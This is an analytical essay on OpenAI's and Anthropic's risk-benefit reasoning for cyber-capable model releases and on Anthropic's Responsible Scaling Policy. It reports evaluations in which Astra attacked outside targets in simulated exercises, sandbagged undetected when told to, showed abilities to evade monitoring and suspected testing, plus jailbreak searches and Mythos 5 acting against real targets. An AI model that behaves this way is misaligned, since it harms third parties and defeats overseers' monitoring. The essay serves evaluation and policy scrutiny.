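In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits through Daybreak Blue, compared with 2.4% through public access. For tasks in which a security team simulates an attack, the figures were 76.9% and 7.4%. Through Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more advanced requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber had completed 95% of that set through Daybreak Red.

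OpenAI was therefore more permissive with a weaker model, which it had rated High, than with Astra. This is a sensible way to limit how much risk is accepted for the sake of benefits, because defenders got the fewest restrictions on the less dangerous model. But OpenAI didn't make this a rule, and in November it gave vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model it rated Critical.

According to the system card, OpenAI would start Daybreak with a limited set of organisations and full production safeguards, then loosen those safeguards over time. This is a slower start than the tests might suggest, and many approved defenders may at first have met the same refusals as everyone else.

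To join Daybreak, defenders must verify their identity, accept limits on use and make legal attestations, and OpenAI monitors what they do. From 1 September, OpenAI also required individual members to use hardware security keys, which partly addresses the risk of a criminal taking over a trusted account. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for defenders such as local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits, which could help those that can't otherwise afford Daybreak.

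As the risk rose from High to Critical, OpenAI accepted that unvetted defenders outside the programme would get less help. In February, it had given logged-in users GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber capabilities by default. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. A user in ChatGPT might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

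### Where OpenAI gives defenders as a reason

The table lists the passages in OpenAI's August and September documents that give defenders' needs as a reason or an aim, along with the decision each passage relates to.

| Date and document | What OpenAI says about defenders | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August, post | Advanced models should help them fix flaws before attackers find them | Eventual deployment in general |
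| 10 August, Daybreak post | They have a narrowing window in which to prepare | Timing and choice of users, for the GPT-5.6 models |
| 10 August, Daybreak post | Ordinary safeguards can block their work | Safeguards, which Daybreak Blue loosens |
| 10 August, Daybreak post | Giving them access is crucial despite the risks | Safeguards and choice of users |
| 1 September, post | Helping them is a central pillar of safety | No specific decision, though it appears among the safeguards |
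| 1 September, post | Daybreak Blue will follow, to expand defensive use | Choice of users, and when they get access |
| 1 September, post | Safeguards may interrupt their work, and OpenAI will keep adjusting them | Safeguards after launch |
| 3 September, system card | The cyber policy should prevent misuse while enabling their work | Safeguards, specifically what Astra refuses |
| 3 September, system card | They must fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, and need suitable tools | Choice of users, and looser safeguards for them |
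| 3 September, system card | Account restrictions may catch some of their valuable work | Choice of users, through wider trusted access |

Neither the post of 18 August nor *Safety overview* (2026), the summary OpenAI published on release day, gives such a reason for releasing Astra. The summary covers Astra's capabilities, safeguards and behaviour.

None of these reasons is relevant to the threshold or explains why OpenAI released Astra to the public in early September. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had delayed the release by some weeks, first because of the pause after the Hugging Face breach and then to make sure the launch was safe. Benefits do affect when OpenAI will widen access to Daybreak. The company said it would do so once it was confident that Astra could "provide defensive benefits" while reducing the potential for misuse. This condition is useful, but OpenAI didn't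 say what evidence would satisfy it.

Only the Daybreak post directly weighs a benefit against a risk. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment, but says that "despite these risks" it considers access for defenders crucial. The framework has no rule that lets a benefit justify a risk of severe harm. OpenAI may have meant only the smaller risks that remain once it has dealt with the severe ones, but the post doesn't make that distinction.

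OpenAI's published documents on Astra don't estimate how much defenders would gain, but they are more specific about the harm. The system card describes three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI considered how much Astra would reduce the skill, time and money an attacker needs for each one. It didn't publish an estimate of how likely the scenarios are, so readers couldn't weigh the harm against the benefit even with an estimate of the benefit.

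The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, using an internal report that OpenAI has published only in summary. OpenAI doesn't say that anyone assessed the defensive benefit. Its rules require it to disclose whatever was decisive in a major deployment, so either the benefit wasn't decisive or the disclosure was incomplete. It seems more likely that the benefit wasn't decisive, because the public version refuses much of the work that defenders most need a model like Astra for. If a benefit influenced the public release, it was probably Astra's general usefulness or its commercial value, neither of which OpenAI weighed in public.

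The completion rates come closest to measuring the benefit, because they show that Astra with Daybreak Blue will do the work defenders ask for. But a criminal who took over a Daybreak account could get proof-of-concept exploits at the same 92% rate as defenders, at least until OpenAI's monitoring caught the account.

### What the outside testers assessed

Irregular measured Astra's skill at cyberattacks. Others tested whether Astra would misbehave and whether its safeguards would hold. SecureBio, a nonprofit, covered biological risks.

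The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute cautioned that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated, so it might behave differently with real targets.

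Two days before the release, OpenAI had reported a more reassuring result from its own test, which was inspired by the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The institute's result shows that such results depend heavily on the test. On 9 September, OpenAI amended the system card to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable across settings.

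Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. At one high reasoning setting, 41% of Astra's samples included a stated suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

Four private firms searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is encouraging, because the firms could see which layer of safeguards had blocked them, an advantage over ordinary attackers. But OpenAI also ran its own searches, with additional access to Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. It then added protections against them.

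The findings about monitoring are more worrying, because monitoring is one of the safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient. The AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but couldn't finish testing how much they help in practice. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When told to underperform on a test without getting caught, Astra usually escaped detection. OpenAI released it anyway, because other tests suggested that it was less likely to break rules. The company said it wouldn't accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate good behaviour, but didn't specify the limit.

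These results matter more as users give Astra more independence. On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents powered by Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser.

No tester was asked to measure whether defenders would fix flaws faster with Astra, and OpenAI didn't report that any tester had judged its safeguards sufficient overall. The outside evidence can therefore help a reader assess the risk, but it can't support a claim that the benefit outweighs that risk.

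### Should defenders get early access?

Anthropic had already faced the question of early access in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The case for early access starts from the head-start argument that OpenAI made in February for GPT-5.3-Codex. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were encountering high refusal rates across the leading models. Those refusals strengthen the case because they block honest security engineers, while attackers can look for a jailbreak or use a model with fewer restrictions.

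GPT-5.6-Cyber provides some evidence that a head start works. OpenAI used it to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and reported them to Google, which issued a fix that protects everyone who installs the update. An executive at the security firm SpecterOps said that in under a day the model had finished work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI chose the testimonial for a product announcement.

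The main reason to doubt that a wider release would help defenders is that people still have to repair the flaws it finds. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges. If maintainers are already struggling to keep up, giving more people a better tool for finding flaws mostly adds to the backlog. Giving the people who write the patches early access, money and staff would help more.

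A more serious objection is that vetting users protects against only one of the two dangers OpenAI identified. It can keep Astra away from criminals, but Astra could still attack an outside system while working for an honest hospital. Defenders are especially exposed to this because they ask the model to break into systems. OpenAI advised Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments and strongly encouraged an automatic review of risky actions, but required neither. It could reasonably require both from anyone who uses Astra with reduced safeguards.

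The order of release also reduced defenders' head start. OpenAI offered the restricted version to the public while most defenders were still waiting for fuller access. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests before any other safeguard intervened, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, an attacker who got past every safeguard could have gained the advanced capabilities before most hospitals did.

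Early access for a small, closely supervised group still seems justified, because the Chrome fix shows what it can achieve and OpenAI can withdraw access if something goes wrong. Google went further with Gemini 4 Argon, giving it to trusted defenders and withholding it from the public. OpenAI could have done the same with Astra for a few weeks, counted the flaws defenders fixed, and published the number before deciding on a wider release.

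## Anthropic: the risk-benefit determination in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to explain in each Risk Report "whether, and if so why" it believes that benefits justify the risks it has identified. OpenAI released Astra under a framework that has no rule for weighing benefits against risks. Anthropic's rule covers all its public models, whereas Google DeepMind's clause applies only to open weights. Anthropic's initial position, in 2023, was that a dangerous model needed certain safeguards however useful it was.

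### Versions 1.0 to 2.2: safeguards before release

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) predicted that AI would create major economic and social value, but its commitments were about catastrophic risk. It defined this as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that wouldn't have occurred otherwise. Anthropic matched levels of capability with safeguards that would keep this risk acceptable. As GovAI explains, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

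Benefits influenced how strict Anthropic's safeguard standards were. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company wrote that it had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" when it designed them. Once the standards were set, a model that reached a threshold needed the matching safeguards. If those weren't ready in time, Anthropic could use interim measures, but only if they also brought the risk down to an acceptable level. Weighing benefits this early has an advantage, because nobody yet has a finished model they want to launch. However, Anthropic didn't specify which benefits it had counted.

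Anthropic was more specific about defence. One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. Anthropic required strong safeguards for these models partly because it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". It set no threshold for cyberattacks but listed them as a capability to investigate, and suggested that strong safeguards might prove unnecessary because defenders could use similar capabilities.

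Asking the same question about both dangers was sensible. But Anthropic wrote of the "potential use" of cyber capabilities for defence, and a capability doesn't protect anyone until it is used. Ferret, the hypothetical flaw-finding model, could have great defensive potential even if half the country's water utilities never installed a patch.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, had also introduced lighter safeguards for trusted users. A model on general release had to withstand intensive attempts to defeat its safeguards, but for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted customers, Anthropic required access controls and monitoring instead. In non-binding plans published at the same time, Anthropic described vetting partners for their trustworthiness and the benefits of their projects as a "compensating control" for these adjustments. Choosing trustworthy partners compensates for weaker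 safeguards by making misuse less likely. A project's benefits can help justify the remaining risk but don't reduce it, and Anthropic didn't say how much extra risk they could justify.

People disagreed about how firmly Anthropic had promised to pause. A critic in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* thought the company had presented its policy misleadingly, since the policy didn't strictly require a pause and Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers argued over an explanation of such commitments that included a promise to delay AI "if needed". One thought it would be odd if this meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones, so the promise had never been quite unconditional. But if Anthropic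 had failed to pause, it would have had to explain why.

The table lists the changes in each version that matter most for benefits, safeguards and outside checks.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safeguards for each level of capability, and a pause if they aren't ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less prescriptive safeguards, with lighter ones for trusted users |
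| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A new CBRN threshold, and two separate thresholds for AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite: unilateral commitments dropped, Risk Reports introduced |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold, and a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews, and approves the reviewers |
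| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised AI research threshold, and disclosure of every redaction |

The risk-benefit determination probably dates from the version 3.0 rewrite, since Anthropic doesn't mention it among its later changes. The introduction to 3.0 already gave the aim of ensuring that, from the perspective of the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs".

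### Why Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. It argued that if it stopped work to build better safeguards while its competitors carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". The world could then end up less safe than if Anthropic had kept going. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

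This argument counts the good that Anthropic does by staying at the frontier as a benefit. It also relies on a forecast, because Anthropic conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". The company could have kept its promise and added an exception for reckless competitors, similar to OpenAI's competitor clause. Anthropic would then have had to pause unless it could show that the exception applied. Under version 3.0, it has to delay only in particular circumstances.

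The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of complaints about Anthropic, saying that the company had abandoned its commitments to slow or stop when it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety or on principle, such as filtering biology questions very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these had been costly, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Even if Amodei is right about all of them, they don't replace a commitment to pause, which would matter most when Anthropic's leaders didn't want to pause.

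The disagreement is partly about how a pause would affect everyone else. Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. In his view, Anthropic's good practices also lead other companies to improve theirs. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which induces others to race, and that a company can set a good example from second place. If he is right, a pause would harm the world less than Anthropic fears, and might slow its competitors a little.

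Anthropic's argument also depends on the length of the pause. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A year's pause would probably cede the frontier to other companies, but a six-week pause might not. The argument therefore justifies dropping an open-ended promise to pause better than it justifies making no firm commitment to even a short delay.

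### What a Risk Report must say about benefits

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat model, it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. It then assesses the overall risk before making the risk-benefit determination.

Anthropic explicitly counts benefits in the determination but says little about which ones qualify. In the introduction to version 3.4, it refers to "benefits to the world", so its own profit presumably isn't enough, but any other benefit could qualify. If Anthropic had built Ferret, it could cite repaired water systems, cheaper software, or help with medical research. Anthropic also expects to assess similar models together. If Ferret were grouped with a harmless coding assistant, the assistant might contribute most of the benefits and Ferret most of the danger. Anthropic has to justify any grouping, which gives readers a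 chance to object.

The policy also has no method for comparing risks with benefits. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to share what it finds, but makes no similar promise about the benefits. A report could contain a hundred pages of tests on Ferret's hacking ability and one sentence saying that the model is very useful to defenders. Studying the risks more closely than the benefits is better than the reverse, but readers can't compare a detailed estimate of risk with an unsupported claim of benefit.

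The policy's most serious omission is a limit on risk that applies regardless of the benefits. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an attack that kills a million people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives. If the same model would save 2,000 lives through better medicine, a simple comparison of expected deaths and lives saved favours releasing it. Some people would accept that result, but many would think nobody should take such a gamble on behalf of a million strangers. Meta avoids the problem by requiring residual risk to be moderate or lower before release. Anthropic's old standard of "acceptable" risk was vague, but it allowed someone to say that a risk was too high whatever the benefits.

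Amodei writes in an essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This is a personal assurance, and the policy contains no test for when it would apply. thezvi complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risks acceptable. If Anthropic's leaders are confident of that from the start, they are unlikely to reach the point where they would stop.

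Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and, if they do, why. If they don't, the policy states no consequence, such as withdrawing a model or halting its training. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide what happens next.

Version 3.4 contains two partial substitutes for a limit. First, Anthropic publishes recommendations for the whole industry, which generally call for a "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic can't promise to follow them alone, but it must discuss, where relevant, whether it has crossed the thresholds and whether it believes its safeguards meet the recommended standard. Readers could then see if Anthropic was falling short of its own recommendations and relying on benefits instead. Second, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve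 its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, including filters at least as robust as its first ones. It therefore can't use a model's value to medicine to justify switching those filters off for the public, though it may exempt trusted users.

The timing of Risk Reports weakens the rule further, because they don't accompany each release. If Anthropic launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't mention benefits in that requirement. Ferret could therefore go on sale in March, and Anthropic might not have to explain why the model's benefits justify its risks until June. By then water utilities might depend on it, and withdrawing it would do harm that never releasing it would have avoided. Anthropic could fix this by requiring the determination before any launch that needs a new risk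 analysis.

### No threshold for cyberattacks

Anthropic's table of thresholds has four rows. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The third covers AI systems that might sabotage important work because they have developed goals of their own, and the fourth covers systems that automate research. None covers cyberattacks, although version 2.2 listed them among the capabilities to investigate.

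Ferret could therefore learn to shut down hundreds of water utilities without crossing any misuse threshold in the policy. The row on automated research mentions weapons development, which might include cyberweapons, but Anthropic says it will test only for the automation of AI research for now. Without a threshold, there is no planned safeguard and no industry-wide recommendation to compare Anthropic's behaviour with.

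The gap also leaves no obvious place for evidence about defenders. Under version 2.2, Anthropic planned to ask experts how much models could increase and reduce cyber threats, and to consider restricting access to such models or releasing them in stages. Anthropic can still do this and can still include cyberattacks in a Risk Report, but the policy requires it to assess only the threat models in the table and any others it selects using criteria it must describe. If it selects cyberattacks, the risk-benefit determination will cover Ferret. If it leaves them out because it expects defenders to cope, it will have used a benefit to exclude the whole risk from the comparison.

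A cyber row would be fairly easy to write. Anthropic could set a threshold for finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems, require restricted access to models above it, and count defensive use when choosing the first users. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a cyber threshold, so Anthropic couldn't easily argue that the subject is too immature for one.

### When the argument depends on competitors

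Anthropic has stricter rules for one kind of justification. They apply if it concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and it is going ahead partly because its own contribution is small. The Risk Report must then cover four more subjects:

- how Anthropic's current and future models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected the risk assessment
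- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what Anthropic has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the report needs explicit approval from the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help hold the company to its public mission. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report themselves, and the Board and the Trust receive it afterwards.

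These are good requirements, and OpenAI sets none like them for its own, less prominent use of competitors' models in judging its safeguards. But the benefits analysis is only required to cover Anthropic's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Those benefits come more from Anthropic's success than from any particular model. An honest analysis would have to subtract the harm Anthropic does by speeding up its competitors.

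Anthropic should also use the same baseline for benefits as for harm. The policy requires it to explain how competitors' models affected its estimate of risk, but doesn't require it to reduce its estimate of the benefit to account for those models. In the earlier example, Anthropic could follow the policy and still weigh Ferret's full seven units of protection against one unit of added harm.

The stricter procedure applies when executives rely on marginal risk, but not when they rely only on benefits. Suppose Anthropic's executives admit that Ferret would do ten units of harm regardless of what competitors sold, but argue that forty units of good make up for it. They can approve the report without the Board or the Trust. If they argued instead that Ferret added only one unit of harm, they would need both to agree. Accepting a large risk because of a model's benefits seems at least as serious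 as accepting a small addition to an existing risk, and Anthropic would do better to require the extra approval for both.

Anthropic's duty to describe its lobbying is unusual, and it gives the company a reason to seek rules that would make marginal-risk arguments unnecessary. But people disagree about whether its lobbying helps bring about such rules. Calvin's complaints also included a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. Amodei has since proposed legislation with a limit that Anthropic's policy doesn't contain. Regulators could block a model's release, or even its training, if they found the risks unacceptable.

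### Can Appendix A serve as a limit?

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic commits to delaying its work in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. In one of these situations, Anthropic has a clear lead.

A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also cross the threshold if Anthropic saw or expected AI progress at double the normal rate, automation was a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend seemed likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one year. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double the rate it would be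 81-fold (9 × 9).

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make a strong case for containment | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
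| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

This limits Anthropic when it leads, because it must then make a strong case for containment, and benefits such as curing diseases or patching hospital software can't substitute for that case. But the limit no longer applies when one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor a field of careful competitors to match, so the appendix doesn't require it to delay. The omission is deliberate, since Anthropic expects a pause to do the most harm in this situation. Uncertainty also removes the limit, because Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, and it admits that it will often lack enough information.

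The size of Anthropic's lead also limits how long it has to wait. If it were four months ahead and needed six months to contain the risk, competitors would catch up before it finished, and its duty to delay would end once its lead was no longer significant. Anthropic might keep waiting, as it says it would strongly consider doing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it wouldn't be required to.

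Anthropic may already be close to having to apply these rules. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

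Both statements can be true, but together they make the appendix hard to apply. It isn't clear whether a company that expects future models to double the pace of progress "will imminently develop" a highly capable one. Even if that condition is met, Anthropic still needs clear evidence that no competitor is about to do the same, which would be hard to find because the leading companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

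Later that month, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. He said the company had raised its safety and security standards and that no incident had prompted the delay. He presented Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary. The delay is evidence that Anthropic is sometimes willing to slow down while it has competitors, but it doesn't show whether Appendix A would make the company slow down when it didn't want to.

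UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering an update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. Anthropic also said that it didn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and create its successors without meaningful human oversight. If it turned that expectation into a prohibition, no benefit could justify letting Claude do this without such oversight under the policy.

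### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes each Risk Report with redactions. It may remove material for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets, safety or privacy, or for other unlisted reasons. Since version 3.4 of the policy, it must disclose every redaction, and it aims to explain each one briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full report. A redaction could easily cover evidence of benefits, such as a customer's name or an unpatched flaw, and public readers would then have to take Anthropic's conclusion on trust.

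An external review would help, but Anthropic must get one only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Redactions are significant if they prevent a reader of the public version from meaningfully judging whether to agree with its conclusions. A heavily redacted report about Ferret wouldn't need a review, because Ferret finds flaws in software and doesn't automate AI research. The Trust can ask for a review of any report, though that review may be private. Anthropic also plans to have outsiders review its progress on security and alignment once it crosses the AI research threshold.

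Anthropic has good rules for choosing reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the individuals involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also looks for reviewers whose reputation gives them a reason to be candid. The reviewers see almost everything and may publish their criticisms, as long as they protect confidential information.

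Reviewers must comment on whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with its key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They must also judge the redactions, but they don't have to comment on benefits. A reviewer could dispute the risk-benefit determination as a key claim, but could also complete the review without mentioning it. METR's review of the August 2026 report, for example, dealt with the section on automated research.

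The reviewers may not have the right expertise either. Anthropic looks for reviewers who know how to test models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. They would be qualified to judge whether Ferret could break into a water utility, but might know little about how many utilities had used it to repair their systems. Anthropic could add a reviewer from the field that is supposed to benefit, such as someone who maintains infrastructure software.

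Reviewers cannot block a decision, and their comments may come too late to influence it. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the Board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes reviews will be finished before the Board and the Trust consider a report, but hasn't committed to this.

Roughly once a year, Anthropic will also pay an outside party to check whether it has followed its main procedures. That review concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the outside party could confirm that a Risk Report contained a risk-benefit determination without assessing its quality. Employees can report, anonymously if they wish, that Anthropic left the determination out, but a weak argument for taking a serious risk would still comply with the policy, so they would have no violation to report.

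The same few executives estimate the benefits, approve most reports and run a company that profits from its models. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, raised this conflict of interest as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in November. He alleged that its leaders warn the public about uncontrollable AI while telling potential investors that self-improving AI is their competitive advantage, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

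Anthropic can also change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. In version 3.4, Anthropic specified that it wouldn't count the AI research threshold as crossed if the overall pace of progress was constant or slowing, even if AI tools made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. That may be right for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement. But the same threshold determines when Appendix A can require a delay and when external review is compulsory, so narrowing it also made both requirements less likely to apply.

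## Anthropic's decisions in 2026: the Risk Reports and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second on 14 August. Both times it concluded that the benefits of its work justified the risks. It made its clearest decision about defensive use in April. Although its policy didn't require it to, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in software.

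### The weighing in February

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is just over 100 pages long, and its risk-benefit determination is two sentences. In the first, Anthropic says it believes the risks are low for each threat model, with the caveat that its work may speed up AI development elsewhere. In the second, it claims to pass a "societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business at the frontier lets it do various useful things. The second sentence opens with "while we believe" but never completes the contrast, possibly because someone cut a clause during editing.

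The preceding four pages or so describe the useful things Anthropic does. It puts extra effort into applications such as life sciences, tries to make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and informs governments and the public about AI. Anthropic gives a few figures, including discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and more than 10,000 scientists who had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days. It doesn't mention defensive use of its models there.

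Nearly all of these benefits come from Anthropic's position as a leading company, not from a particular model. Readers can't tell from them whether the good done by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, justifies that model's dangers. However, Anthropic counts only the benefits it provides beyond those of the industry as a whole. This is stricter than its policy requires and avoids claiming credit for work that a competitor's model would have done anyway.

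### The weighing in August

The August report is 186 pages long, and three of the four risk ratings in it are higher than they were in February.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low |
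| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Cyberattacks | Not rated | Not rated |
| Defensive use among the benefits | No | Yes |
| Cost-benefit test | Passed | Passed |

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the benefits that Anthropic named this time. They include its refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for some safety laws, its publications, and the way it handled Mythos Preview. thezvi sees some merit in several of these but thinks Anthropic obviously can't be objective about the conclusion. He summarises the argument as "You should see the other guy."

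Anthropic rated every risk as low, so it presumably didn't need the marginal-risk argument, which requires approval from the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But several of the benefits are valuable only if other companies behave worse than Anthropic. A comparison with competitors can therefore still support the conclusion without anyone having to approve it, and the policy doesn't cover this case.

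In cybersecurity, Anthropic counts its help to software defenders as a benefit, but its August 2026 Risk Report has no chapter or rating for the harm its models could do to the same software. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, still calls cyber the biggest driver of change in it. The UK's AI Security Institute had run one challenge 122 times in late July on several models with open internet access. In ten runs, models took action against real targets, and Mythos 5, with its normal safeguards removed, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating mainly because of these actions.

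thezvi also finds it odd to leave cyberattacks out, though he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic published its criteria for choosing threat models in February. They cover the likely damage, the part AI would play, historical precedent, and how much warning there would be. None of them mentions defenders, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have excluded cyberattacks because it expects defenders to cope. But it could hardly justify including the defensive benefit in the comparison while leaving out the attacks.

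The benefits of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, are also hard to count. Holding back a dangerous model prevents harm that Anthropic would otherwise have caused, but that isn't a reason to have built the model. The partners' work fixing flaws is a benefit, but mostly if attackers would soon have found those flaws with another developer's model.

Anthropic's August assessment also covers Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The public gets no direct benefit from an unreleased model, but someone could still steal it, and it could still misbehave inside the company. Its benefits would have to come mainly from faster research at Anthropic, and Anthropic itself treats faster AI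 progress as partly a danger.

### What would have reversed the conclusion?

It is hard to tell from either report what finding would have made Anthropic fail its own test. In February, Anthropic wrote that the section on benefits might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose, and that it didn't want to stay at the frontier "at all costs". This implies that some level of risk would be too high, but Anthropic didn't specify that level. The ratings for three threats then rose, but the conclusion stayed the same. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic acknowledged in August that the balance could shift as its systems become more capable.

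The risk ratings are hard to interpret. In a changelog entry of 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk rating in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low". Seven weeks later it raised the rating to "low", though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". The extra caution is welcome. But since the rating was first misstated and later raised as a precaution, readers can't use it to judge how much benefit is needed to outweigh the risk.

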